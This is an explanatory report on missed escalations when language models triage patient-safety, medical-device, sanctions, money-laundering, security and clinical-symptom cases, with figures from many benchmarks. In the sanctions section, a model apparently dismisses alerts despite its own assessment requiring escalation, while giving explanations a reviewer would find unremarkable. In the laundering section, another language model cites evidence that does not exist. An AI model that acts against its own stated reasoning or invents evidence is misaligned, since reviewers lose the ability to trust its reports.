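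Ambiguous cases can also be missed. If the hospital closes every file that the model calls non-reportable, nobody will decide the cases that the rules don't settle. GPT-5 would have closed 51 of the 257 ambiguous cases this way, and GPT-5.5 only two. On complete cases the two models were less than one percentage point apart, so a hospital that tested only clear reports would have had little warning of this difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy of the 15 models (95.3%), but it would have closed 14 times as many ambiguous cases as GPT-5.5.

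MedGemma would also have closed only two ambiguous cases, but it classified nearly all the other cases as reportable. It found 96% of the reportable cases across the whole test, but only 38% of the cases it classified as reportable actually were. A model can achieve a low miss rate by escalating nearly everything, so the rate means little without the number of needless escalations.

Han and colleagues warn that over-reporting would overwhelm safety staff, and the problem would be worse in practice than in their test. About 30% of the test cases were reportable. By calculation, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about 5% of the non-reportable cases, and 86% of all the cases it flagged were reportable. If only 0.5% of a hospital's incident reports were reportable and the error rates stayed the same, only about 9% of the flagged reports would be reportable, or ten needless escalations for each correct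 one. A hospital might still accept this, since specialists would have to read only about one report in 18.

When a fact was missing, GPT-5.5 decided without asking any questions in 16% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 9%, GPT-OSS-120B in 77% and MedGemma in nearly all. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy was 91.9%, so it must have answered correctly in about half of the cases where it asked nothing. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since the report alone was compatible with either answer.

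### What PSEBench leaves out

Two of the five rules that were hardest on average across all 15 models concern products and devices, one covering contaminated products and the other air bubbles in the bloodstream. Han and colleagues explain that these rules combine several conditions with exceptions, and that models often settle on an answer when only some of the conditions are met. The easiest rules, such as the one on restraints and bed rails, depend on one fact that is explicit in the report.

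Even the device rules don't include the federal test for malfunctions. Minnesota's rule on contaminated products, for example, applies only if a patient died or suffered a serious injury. A good score on PSEBench therefore doesn't show that a model would escalate a report of a silent infusion pump that hurt nobody. Minnesota also defines "serious injury" differently. Needing a higher level of care for more than 48 hours can qualify, whereas a hospital stay alone does not qualify under the federal device rule.

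The models would probably do worse in a hospital than on the cases Han and colleagues made. Each report entered the test only if a language model could correctly recover its facts, and Han and colleagues dropped any report that still failed after three attempts. This check keeps the answers reliable, but it also removes reports whose facts a language model cannot find, which are the ones a triage model is most likely to miss. Han and colleagues acknowledge that real reports can be far more disorganised, with poor grammar and private abbreviations.

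The test is also less varied than one would expect from 5,074 cases. All 257 ambiguous cases come from 11 templates, about 23 per template. GPT-5's 51 dismissals could therefore come from misreading two or three gaps in the rules, and GPT-5.5's much better result might not carry over to new templates.

Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of the cases together and found them realistic. They agreed with the intended answer in 28 of 30 complete cases, 29 of 30 cases with a missing fact and all 30 ambiguous cases. They disputed the answers to 6.7% of the complete cases they reviewed, while GPT-5.5 got only 2.2% of complete cases wrong, so some of its errors may be errors in the answer key. For the same reason, the small gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on complete cases is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

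### Late and mislabelled reports

Device makers have made these decisions for decades without language models, and their record is far from perfect. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared when makers learned of each event with when FDA received the report, using the same 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022.

In the study, 600,497 reports demonstrably missed the legal deadline of 30 days, and another 685,094 had missing or invalid dates. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late. BMJ Group, the study's publisher, overstated the finding when it announced that more than 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline. The study described these reports as "not demonstrably submitted" on time, as quoted in *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory Deadline* (Healthcare Purchasing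 News, 2025).

Two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the maker learned of the event. The late reports covered 1,004 deaths, about 198,000 injuries and about 401,000 malfunctions. Reports were late more often for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%). However, more than half of the late reports came from three makers and 13 devices, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often a typical company reports late.

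A company may recognise a serious case at once and still file the report too slowly, so a late report is not always a missed escalation. Everhart and colleagues could not determine why the reports were late. BD, whose infusion pumps were among the devices with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports stemmed from an inspection in March 2020. If the inspection found events that BD had not recognised as reportable, those late reports were also missed escalations.

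People also mislabel reports they do file. The 2021 study of deaths used software to search reports not labelled as deaths for signs that the patient had died. These reports held about 17% of the device events that ended in death, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. An earlier study of MitraClip, an implant for leaking heart valves, found that makers or others had labelled 97 of 392 patient deaths (24.7%) as injuries or malfunctions, according to *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter* in Cardiovascular News. The reports described deaths in words such as "expired" and "passed away", so a search for "died" would not have found them all.

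The FDA disputed that all the reports in the 2021 study were misclassified. According to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, an FDA spokesperson said that an event is not automatically classified as a death in the database because the report contains a word like "death". A patient can die of something unrelated to the device, and the 17% may include such cases.

Makers also sometimes classify reports as more serious than they should. Babic and colleagues found two reports labeled as deaths among their 943, both involving users of a blood glucose meter, and consider both labels wrong. In one case, the family said the death had nothing to do with the device. In the other, the user had many health problems and there was no sign that the meter was involved. The second label is easier to defend, because FDA requires it when the cause of death is unknown, and a wrong glucose reading could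 contribute to a death without anyone noticing.

None of these figures is a human miss rate comparable to GPT-5.5's 1.3%. The late and mislabelled reports all eventually reached FDA, and the database doesn't include complaints that makers wrongly and permanently closed. The people handling complaints also worked from incomplete accounts of real events, while GPT-5.5 read tidy reports and could ask for most missing facts. For a fairer comparison, a researcher could take complaints that makers first closed and later reported, give a model the originals without the later findings, and count how many it escalates.

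## Suspicious-activity and sanctions alerts

That kind of comparison would be much harder to make for bank alerts. Suspicious activity reports are secret, so outsiders cannot see which alerts led to one, and banks seldom reopen alerts they have closed. Researchers have mostly tested models on invented customers, simulated laundering, and thefts recorded on public blockchains.

### From monitoring rule to report

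The bank's software might raise an alert about the café owner's four cash deposits under a rule that matches three or more deposits just under $10,000 within seven days. A first-level analyst compares the deposits with the customer's profile and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who looks further, for example at linked accounts and earlier alerts. If the legal conditions for filing are met, the bank files a suspicious activity report and keeps monitoring the account. The FFIEC describes a similar chain in its manual for US bank examiners and warns that a breakdown at any point can affect reporting.

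Sanctions alerts follow a shorter process. Software compares the names of customers and payment parties with official lists of people and organisations that banks must not serve. If two names are similar enough, an analyst checks the name and date of birth and dismisses the alert only if the customer is clearly someone else. Otherwise the analyst sends it to a second-level investigator.

A case can drop out at any of these steps, often leaving little trace. According to *Suspicious Activity Governance*, by the accounting firm Doeren Mayhew, FinCEN has encouraged but not required banks to document a decision not to file, and a short statement is usually enough. Examiners still follow FFIEC instructions to check that a bank has procedures for documenting these decisions. A case that matches no rule never reaches such a decision, so the bank has nothing to document.

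A bank can therefore count the alerts its staff confirmed, but not the crimes they overlooked. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at OCBC, a Singapore bank that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The labels come from police seizure orders and analysts' decisions, so a mule whom both missed can appear in the data as an innocent customer. Published sensitivity figures in this field usually give the share of known offenders that a model finds. U.S. Bank filed its 2,121 late reports only because it went back over old transactions.

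Sanctions screening is easier to test because the lists are public. A researcher who invents a customer knows whether that customer is on a list.

### A test with 12,200 invented customers

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) reports what appears to be the first public test to measure both kinds of error when language models make the first-level decision under a written policy. Huyut works for a Turkish bank, and Turkish law restricts sending customer data abroad, so the test used open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers. Huyut preregistered the test, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models.

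Of the 12,200 customers, 1,200 represented real people on the UK or EU sanctions lists. Their names appeared as a Turkish bank might record them, for example with Turkish spelling, a different word order or typing errors. Half had a date of birth that matched the list, and the other half were supposed to have a minor discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers did not represent listed people. Some had the same name as a listed person but a different date of birth, some had the same date of birth and a similar surname, and the rest represented the general population.

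The policy allowed a dismissal only if the date of birth conflicted with every date on the list, or if the name differed from every listed name and alias. Minor date discrepancies and spelling variants did not count as evidence. Huyut compared three models applying this policy with three fixed rules. One escalated every alert, one escalated only exact date matches, and the "policy rule" dismissed an alert only if the dates conflicted.

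An initial name search raised an alert on the right entry for 1,117 of the 1,200 listed persons. The table shows how many of these alerts each method then dismissed. Some counts are calculated from Huyut's percentages.

| Method | Missed, of 1,117 | Missed without the faulty cases, of 1,097 | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalate everything** | 0 | 0 | 135.5 |
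| **Exact date rule** | about 548 | about 528 | 24.4 |
| **Policy rule** | 20 | 0 | 24.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 21 | 21 | 16.9 |
| **Qwen3.8-Flash-Next** | 25 | 24 | 7.0 |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 17 | 17 | 0.6 |

The models missed 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed persons and escalated far fewer innocent customers than the policy rule. Most of the reduction came from customers who shared a listed person's date of birth and had a similar surname. The rule escalated all of these customers because it cannot distinguish a different surname from a different spelling of the same one. Gemma escalated seven innocent customers, compared with 298 for the rule.

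Huyut decided in advance that a model would pass the safety test if its miss rate was clearly no more than two percentage points above the policy rule's, and all three models passed. But the rule should not have missed anyone, because no listed person was supposed to have a conflicting date, so Huyut traced the rule's misses.

The cause was a mistake in the program that generated the fictional customers. To create a minor discrepancy, it sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth. If the result was 0 or above 28, it used the 18th instead. The policy treats the 18th as a conflict for someone born on the 30th. The mistake affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had raised an alert. The rule correctly dismissed all 20 under the policy, but the test counted these dismissals as misses. The models escalated them in 59 of 60 decisions, which broke the policy but made the models look as safe as the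 rule.

Without the affected customers, the policy rule misses nobody and no model passes, because the upper confidence limits for the models' extra misses are 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points, above the two-point margin. Two affected customers had appeared in a smaller pilot, but Huyut did not investigate them at the time. Huyut did not generate corrected customers afterwards, so nobody knows how the models would have handled them.

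The rule's perfect score is partly due to the design, in which every remaining listed person had a date that the policy accepts. A real sanctions list may contain a wrong year of birth, and a real customer may use false identity documents. The rule would dismiss the alert in either case. The result is therefore better evidence that the models failed to follow the policy than that the rule is safe.

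### Why each model missed people

The three models made different mistakes. DeepSeek missed 21 listed persons, 18 of them because it labelled the dates as conflicting. Nearly all of its misses involved minor discrepancies, which the policy says are not conflicts. According to Huyut, an earlier benchmark, *OpenSanctions Pairs*, found the same error. Eleven of Gemma's 17 misses happened because it treated a reordered or mistyped name as a different name.

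Qwen missed 24 listed persons, and it dismissed 17 of them even though its own assessment gave no grounds for dismissal. It usually labelled the name a variant and the date compatible, which requires escalation under the policy, but dismissed the alert anyway. A reviewer who read only the explanation would find nothing wrong with it.

Huyut suggests letting ordinary software compare the dates and asking the model only about names. A further check would catch decisions that contradict the model's own assessment. Judging by the recorded causes, these changes would have left three misses for DeepSeek, one for Qwen and 11 for Gemma. Nobody has tested the combination, and a model asked a narrower question may make new mistakes.

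Whether 291 fewer needless escalations justify Gemma's 17 misses depends on how rare listed customers are. In this test, about one customer in ten was on a list, so the model saved only 17 reviews for each miss. If one customer in 100,000 were listed and innocent customers raised alerts at the same rate, it would save more than 180,000 reviews for each miss. A real bank would probably save far fewer, because few innocent customers have the same date of birth and nearly the same surname as someone on a list.

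### Names that never raise an alert

The name search missed more listed persons than any of the models did. It used fuzzy matching, which compares spellings and tolerates small differences, and raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed persons (6.9%). A bank using this search with Gemma would have missed 100 listed persons, 83 because of the search and 17 because of the model. Of the 83, 62 had Arabic names in a Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. The search found 69% of the people in that group, compared with all of those whose names were spelled exactly as listed.

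Huyut then added a second search based on embeddings, numerical representations that can place similar names close together even when they use different alphabets. This search found 22 more of the listed persons and raised the number of alerts from 5,823 to 7,383. Each model escalated 20 to 22 more listed persons, but the policy rule escalated only two more because it dismissed names below the old similarity cut-off. A bank that widens its search therefore gains little if it still uses the old cut-off to dismiss alerts.

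A real bank missed a sanctioned customer in the same way, according to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) from OFSI, the UK Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions. In February 2023, a person under UK sanctions used a British passport to open an account with Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland. The passport left out a middle name and spelled the forename and surname slightly differently from the sanctions list. These spelling differences are common when translating from Russian to English, but the screening software raised no alert.

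A separate check for politicians and other prominent people did flag the customer, because it used a commercial list that included the variant spelling. Two weeks later a reviewer found that the customer had been on sanctions lists, but concluded that both the UK and the EU had since removed the name, when only the EU had. The bank had no explicit instruction to escalate every possible sanctions connection, so the account stayed open for four more days and received another £75,000. The bank discovered the mistake while investigating a related account. OFSI fined it £160,000, half of what it would have imposed if the bank had not reported the breach itself.

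Language models might compare names better than fuzzy matching does. In the Federal Reserve study mentioned earlier, Allen and Hatfield tested both on 2,756 pairs of organisation names or street addresses, half of which were true matches. The larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. Even if the language models found every true match, the fuzzy method must have missed about a tenth of them. The 11% does not show how many the language models missed.

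Allen and Hatfield left out personal names because the US lists contain so many transliterations. They also used organisations from only ten countries, nearly all in Europe or the English-speaking world. The study therefore doesn't cover the names that Huyut's search most often missed.

Speed is another obstacle. The larger models needed almost half a second per pair, so comparing one new customer with the 7,103 entries in Huyut's list would take nearly an hour if the comparisons ran one after another. Allen and Hatfield propose a cascade in which a model judges only pairs with a mid-range fuzzy-matching score. The cascade cut the running time by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy on their data. But it rejects any pair that scores below 45 out of 100 without running the model, so it could still miss a name in an unfamiliar transliteration.

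### Real alerts at a payment company

Results on real customers are much worse than Huyut's. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 11,846 watchlist alerts at TikTok Pay, of which only 156 (1.3%) were true matches. Several of the researchers work for ByteDance, TikTok's developer.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found 70.5% of the true matches when used alone. It missed 46 people and wrongly matched about 4,000 others. Wrong matches harm customers, because a match usually prevents someone from opening an account.

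The team then used GPT-4o in a system called ARIA, which questions the model about its own reasoning, asks compliance staff for help when its confidence is low, and stores their answers for later cases. With 1,000 questions, ARIA found 89.1% of the true matches and missed 17. With no limit on questions, it asked 3,121, about one for every four alerts, and found 94.3%, but still missed nine people and wrongly matched nearly 1,400.

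The paper credits human experts with 100% on both measures, presumably because their decisions were the answer key, as in the GSK test.

Several things could explain the gap between the two tests. Huyut's models are about two years newer than GPT-4o, and they worked from a clear policy and complete, tidy records. Real customer files are messier, and the rules at TikTok Pay could change during the test. A bank can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real alerts without a test of current models on them.

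A bank should be equally cautious if a vendor claims that its model has never missed a true match, and should ask how many true matches the test contained and who labelled them. Even a perfect result on 156 true matches would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 1.9%.

### Simulated laundering alerts

Suspicious transactions are harder to judge than names because there is no public list to check them against. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) therefore uses simulated data. Its main dataset contains 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's confidential records. Each system had to dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert.

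In the simplest setup, a language model received a summary of the alert and some of the transactions. A second version also retrieved the bank's policies, customer information and similar past cases, and had to cite them in its explanation. The full system added "counterfactual checks", which change or remove an important fact and test whether the decision and explanation change accordingly. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

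| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Escalated alerts that were suspicious | Needless escalations per 1,000 suspicious alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple rules** | 78% | 18% | 3,550 |
| **Model trained on summary figures** | 66% | 42% | 910 |
| **Model trained on transaction networks** | 71% | 46% | 830 |
| **Language model alone** | 60% | 31% | 1,340 |
| **Language model with retrieval** | 73% | 49% | 760 |
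| **Full system** | 75% | 53% | 670 |

Without retrieval, the language model missed 40% of the suspicious alerts. Both older machine-learning methods caught more of them and escalated fewer alerts needlessly. Only 62% of the evidence the language model cited existed. Adding retrieval raised that share to 96% and cut the number of missed alerts by about a third.

Torres and colleagues report that the full system performed best overall, with the highest F1 score (0.62, against 0.29 for the rules), but the rules missed fewer suspicious alerts. For every 1,000 suspicious alerts, the full system would miss 30 more than the rules and save about 2,900 reviews. The full system is the better choice only if missing one suspicious alert is less bad than doing about 100 extra reviews.

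These percentages are uncertain. The paper does not name the language models, give the number of suspicious alerts in the test, or report margins of error. Some of the alerts counted as missed may have gone to "monitor", in which case the bank would have kept watching the customer.

The task is also artificial because simulated launderers follow patterns that the simulator's designers thought of. The researchers also wrote guidance on typical patterns for the model to retrieve. A new laundering scheme would match neither the simulated patterns nor the guidance. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that methods can adapt too closely to simulated patterns and that the methods' gains may not carry over to a bank.

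Even real transactions may have artificial labels. In *TRACK*, Lim, Tae and colleagues (2027) combined five datasets, two of them real, in which 0.03% to 0.95% of transactions were flagged. They counted an account as suspicious if it had at least one flagged transaction. They note that this rule does not represent cases that a bank recognises only through outside information or an investigator's judgement. The café owner's street festivals would be an example of such outside information.

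### A bank that lets another model decide

At OCBC, an ordinary machine-learning classifier, not a language model, determines which alerts people read. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, using 280 features such as the age of the account and the ratio of money coming in to money going out. Analysts review about 100 of them. A language model then explains the main reasons for the classifier's scores in plain English.

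Zhang and colleagues report that after the new system replaced a set of fixed rules, alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, and the share that analysts confirmed as money mules rose from 61% to 89%. Confirmed mules therefore rose from roughly 130 to 270 a month. The improvement came from the classifier, so it is not evidence that a language model can triage alerts.

About one in five known mules scored below the threshold for review. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, and say a lower one would produce more alerts than their analysts could handle. The FFIEC tells US examiners that banks should not set alert volume solely to match existing staff, but this guidance does not apply to a bank in Singapore.

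The true share of missed mules could be much higher, because Zhang and colleagues measured it only among cases that people had reviewed. If 0.5% of the roughly 25,000 cases left unread each week were mules, the bank would miss about 125 a week, more than the 89 it finds.

The language models' explanations of alerts could also cause misses. In a test on 20 confirmed money mules, the models sometimes overstated a feature's importance tenfold or misread the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. Analysts use these explanations to judge whether an alert is plausible before they investigate it fully, so a wrong explanation could lead them to close a valid alert. The study did not measure how often this happened.

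### Tracing stolen money

An investigation can also miss most of a crime after an alert has correctly flagged it. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 real cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025, using 5.05 million public transfer records. An AI agent started with a few known transfers from each case and had up to 50 rounds of searching to find the other transfers that earlier researchers had linked to laundering.

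With GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, an average of 80.8% of the transfers the agent submitted were correct. It found an average of 59.7% of the laundering transfers in each case, but this figure gives a case with 20 laundering transfers the same weight as one with 431,719. Across all cases, the agent found only about 12,000 of the 692,000 laundering transfers, or 1.7%.

The three largest cases account for nearly all of that gap. The agent found less than 2% of the transfers in each, and it had retrieved fewer than 2.5% of the relevant records before it stopped. More than 85% of the transfers it submitted were correct, so a manager who checked only those would have no sign that it had missed almost all of the transfers.

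In the BadgerDAO case, the searches returned all 189 laundering transfers, so more searching would not have helped. The agent submitted six transfers, of which only one was correct.

Fu and colleagues ran each case only once. Some omissions did little harm. In one case, 192 of the 193 transfers that the agent retrieved but left out were for zero amounts. An investigator also doesn't need every transfer to identify a thief or freeze an account. The results show that the agent cannot yet produce a complete account of a large case. Because every case began with a known crime, they don't measure how often a model would wrongly close an alert.

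### Transactions that nobody monitored

TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to violate the Bank Secrecy Act. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank deliberately excluded most cheques, all domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearing house and many other transactions from its monitoring software. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. The bank added no new monitoring rules from 2014 to 2022, even though it knew of gaps and introduced new products.

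Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023, one with the help of five employees. FinCEN found that the bank had wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case.

A language model that triages alerts could not have found a crime in the unmonitored 92%, because the software raised no alerts there. If the model had handled all of the bank's alerts correctly, its measured sensitivity would still have been 100%. Any test that starts with alerts, including the one at TikTok Pay, leaves out crimes that raised no alert.

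Some of the laundering happened in front of the bank's staff, so monitoring more transactions would not have been enough. From 2017 to 2021 the bank handled more than $400 million for a launderer named Da Ying Sze, mostly in cash that Sze often carried into branches in bags. According to regulators' findings quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the bank was late in reporting much of this activity as suspicious. It filed the routine reports that US law requires for large cash transactions, but more than 500 of them did not identify Sze, so an analyst or a model searching for Sze's name would have missed them.

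## How a model comes to dismiss a serious case

A triage system can miss a serious case before the model reads the report, while the model judges it, or afterwards, when ordinary software uses the model's answer to place the report in a queue. The short reports quoted below are invented.

### A decisive fact that never reaches the model

> Patient felt unwell after her second dose and is now better.
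> Details in the attached discharge letter.

Suppose a letter attached to an e-mail shows that a patient spent two nights in hospital, which makes her reaction serious in the legal sense. If the software passes on only the text of the e-mail, even a perfect model has no reason to escalate the case. The same can happen if the hospital stay is on page nine and the software cuts the text off after page eight, if it skips the table that records the stay, or if a translation turns "admitted" into "seen".

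In Zhou and Li's test of patients' messages, which were up to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, BioBERT, one of the older classifiers tested, read only the first 256 tokens. It rated 8 of the 26 emergencies at least two levels too low. The limit was probably not the main reason, because a word-counting classifier without it did almost as badly.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) measured the effect of a missing fact more directly, using commands to industrial machines. A command can be safe or dangerous depending on what the machine is doing, so the test used 15 pairs of cases that differed only in the machine's state. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, given only the text of the command, treated both cases alike in all 15 pairs. Adding the safety rules did not change this result. When the researchers also supplied the machine's state, the model treated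 only two pairs alike.

These counts show only whether the state influenced the answer, not whether the answer was correct. The state had no influence on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which still gave the same answer within each of the 15 pairs when it had both the rules and the state. Better instructions would therefore not help the woman in hospital until the software passes on the letter, and a weak model might ignore the letter even then.

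### An empty search that looks like good news

> Infusion pump stopped without an alarm. Patient unharmed.
> Search for earlier injuries from this fault: no results.

A search may return nothing only because it used a misspelt product name. The best evidence on how models treat empty results comes from computer security. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. They sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. GPT-4.1 had to investigate each alert by searching the records, then dismiss or escalate it.

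Five common ways of organising the model's work were tested, and the best missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). One of the five methods, ReAct, has the model choose each search after reading the result of the previous one. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The simplest method, which lets the model run a few searches before deciding, dismissed 80.0% and 27.6% in the same two situations.

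Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 misses followed searches that returned nothing. An alert dismissed after an empty search was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Attacks made up 18.4% of the alerts that the model dismissed after finding nothing, and 18.0% of all alerts in the sample. Dismissing alerts after an empty search can still look sensible, because 937 of those dismissals were correct.

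Searching for longer did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two searches returned nothing. Four of the five methods also retrieved fewer records before a dismissal than before an escalation, even though nobody checks dismissals.

These figures show only an association. Some attacks may leave few traces, but that cannot explain most of the misses, because at least one of the five methods escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts using the same records.

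Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA that records a search that finds nothing as a gap in the evidence. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if its investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert. One model investigates and proposes a decision, another challenges the proposal, and a judge decides. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and made about 12 needless escalations. It escalated 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five earlier methods had missed.

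The reduction in misses apparently did not come from the challenger or the judge. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time to dismiss a harmless alert. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone found 50, as many as the full system. These results fit the idea that the rule for handling empty searches matters most, but the researchers did not test it separately.

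The attack was also unusually easy to tell from normal activity. Two types of web-server alert made up 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a fixed rule that escalated those two types would have beaten AIDA. The researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which may have helped it detect the pattern.

On a different attack, AIDA still found 19 of 20 attack alerts. It missed the other one after searching the records for a web address that appeared only in the original alert. The investigator, the challenger and the judge all accepted that search result as enough to dismiss the alert.

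A model can also decide a case without asking for a fact missing from the report, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did in PSEBench.

### A serious case in the middle category

> Pump ran a full bag of medicine into the patient in ten minutes. Nurse clamped the line.
> Third time on our ward this week.

If this complaint calls for a 5-day report, putting it in the ordinary queue is under-triage, but a test that counts only dismissals would score it as safe.

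*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) shows how much such a test can miss. Gabriel and Olawuyi work for Iyawo Health, which provides an AI triage service to Nigerian clinics. They gave three models descriptions of 200 invented patients with fever, including symptoms, vital signs and a malaria test result, and had them choose between "refer now", "refer today" and "treat here" for each patient.

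Strict sensitivity is the share of "refer now" patients a model also rates "refer now". Lenient sensitivity is the share of those patients it rates anything other than "treat here". Llama 3.1 8B rated 23 of the 100 emergencies "refer now" and the other 77 "refer today", so its strict sensitivity was 23% and its lenient sensitivity was 100%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

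| Model | Strict sensitivity | Lenient sensitivity | "Refer today" patients rated "treat here" | "Treat here" patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100% | 100% | 4 of 60 | 19 of 40 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 100% | 21 of 60 | 9 of 40 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 23% | 100% | 29 of 60 | 2 of 40 |

A program that answered "refer today" for everyone would also have a lenient sensitivity of 100%, but its strict sensitivity would be zero. Lenient sensitivity is still useful for counting missed escalations if a specialist promptly reads every case in the middle category, but the calculation then has to include every patient who needs a referral. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B would dismiss 29 of 160 such patients (18%), and Llama 3.3 70B would dismiss 21 (13%) despite its perfect scores on emergencies.

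Newer products make errors similar to those of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The service under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but told patients with imminent respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), it also over-triaged 64.8% of the low-risk cases, so it was not simply too relaxed.

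Other evidence suggests that language models seldom rate an emergency as routine. In Zhou and Li's test, the four leading language models rated none of the 26 emergencies two or more levels too low, while the older classifiers did so for 27% to 31% of them. But the language models rated 35% to 58% of the emergencies one level too low, as needing a clinician within one or two days. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, underrating 15 of the 26. An organisation would have caught all of these emergencies by reading the top two levels every day, but would have left a third or more of them waiting if it read only the top level straight away.

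### Mild wording, different audiences and other languages

> Dad has been a bit muddled since the new tablets and had a little fall.
> Probably just his age, nothing urgent.

New confusion and a fall could be signs of a dangerous reaction, but the son plays both down. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that in borderline cases, the odds that ChatGPT Health would change its recommendation were 11.7 times as high when family or friends made light of the symptoms. Most changes were towards less urgent care. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. A reporter who ticks "not serious" on a form could influence a model in the same way.

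Some people mention danger only indirectly. An older person thinking of suicide may give away possessions or save up tablets without using the word. *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists poor recognition of indirect signs among the weaknesses of three current models. The study did not compare direct and indirect versions of the same question, so its error rates also reflect other difficulties.

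A developer's instructions can matter as much as the report. In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026) gave GPT-5.2 Instant the same 24 urgent cases three times, each time with a different role: answering a patient, helping a general physician or helping an orthopaedic surgeon. Two surgeons judged whether each answer recommended urgent assessment in time. They also counted an answer as under-triage if it used urgent words but reassured the reader enough to cause a delay.

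In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three models in July 2026. Fifty of the questions described emergencies. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on cases written in Japanese.

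| Test | Model | Urgent cases rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| **Shoulder and elbow** (Gökmen and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 Instant, answering a patient | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| | GPT-5.2 Instant, helping a general physician | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| | GPT-5.2 Instant, helping a surgeon | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| **Breathing problems** (Xiao and colleagues) | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) |
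| | Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| **Depression in old age** (Xiao and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| | Seed2.0 Pro | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| **Japanese symptom descriptions** (Harada) | GPT-4o-mini | 99.7–100% of answers |

Chance may explain part of the difference in the shoulder and elbow test, because the researchers asked for only one answer per case and audience, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. In the breathing study, researchers asked every question twice. The two answers differed greatly in urgency for 2 of 150 questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 5 with Gemini and 8 with Grok. For example, a model might recommend emergency care in one answer and routine care in the other.

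The error rates for breathing problems may be understated. All 50 emergencies called for the highest level of urgency, so any unacceptable answer must have either rated the urgency too low or given no recommendation. For ChatGPT-5.5, the published counts are 42 acceptable answers and 4 that were too low, which leaves 4. But only 2 of its answers in the whole test gave no recommendation, so at least 2 are unexplained. The counts for the other two models have similar gaps.

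Harada did not test the same cases in another language, so the Japanese result does not establish a language problem. The instructions are a more likely cause. Harada told GPT-4o-mini to behave as a layperson and avoid treatment advice, so it may have predicted what an ordinary person would do instead of what that person should do. For a sudden severe headache that got worse with movement, its most common answer was self-care. The test also had only six urgent scenarios, which Harada combined with different invented patients.

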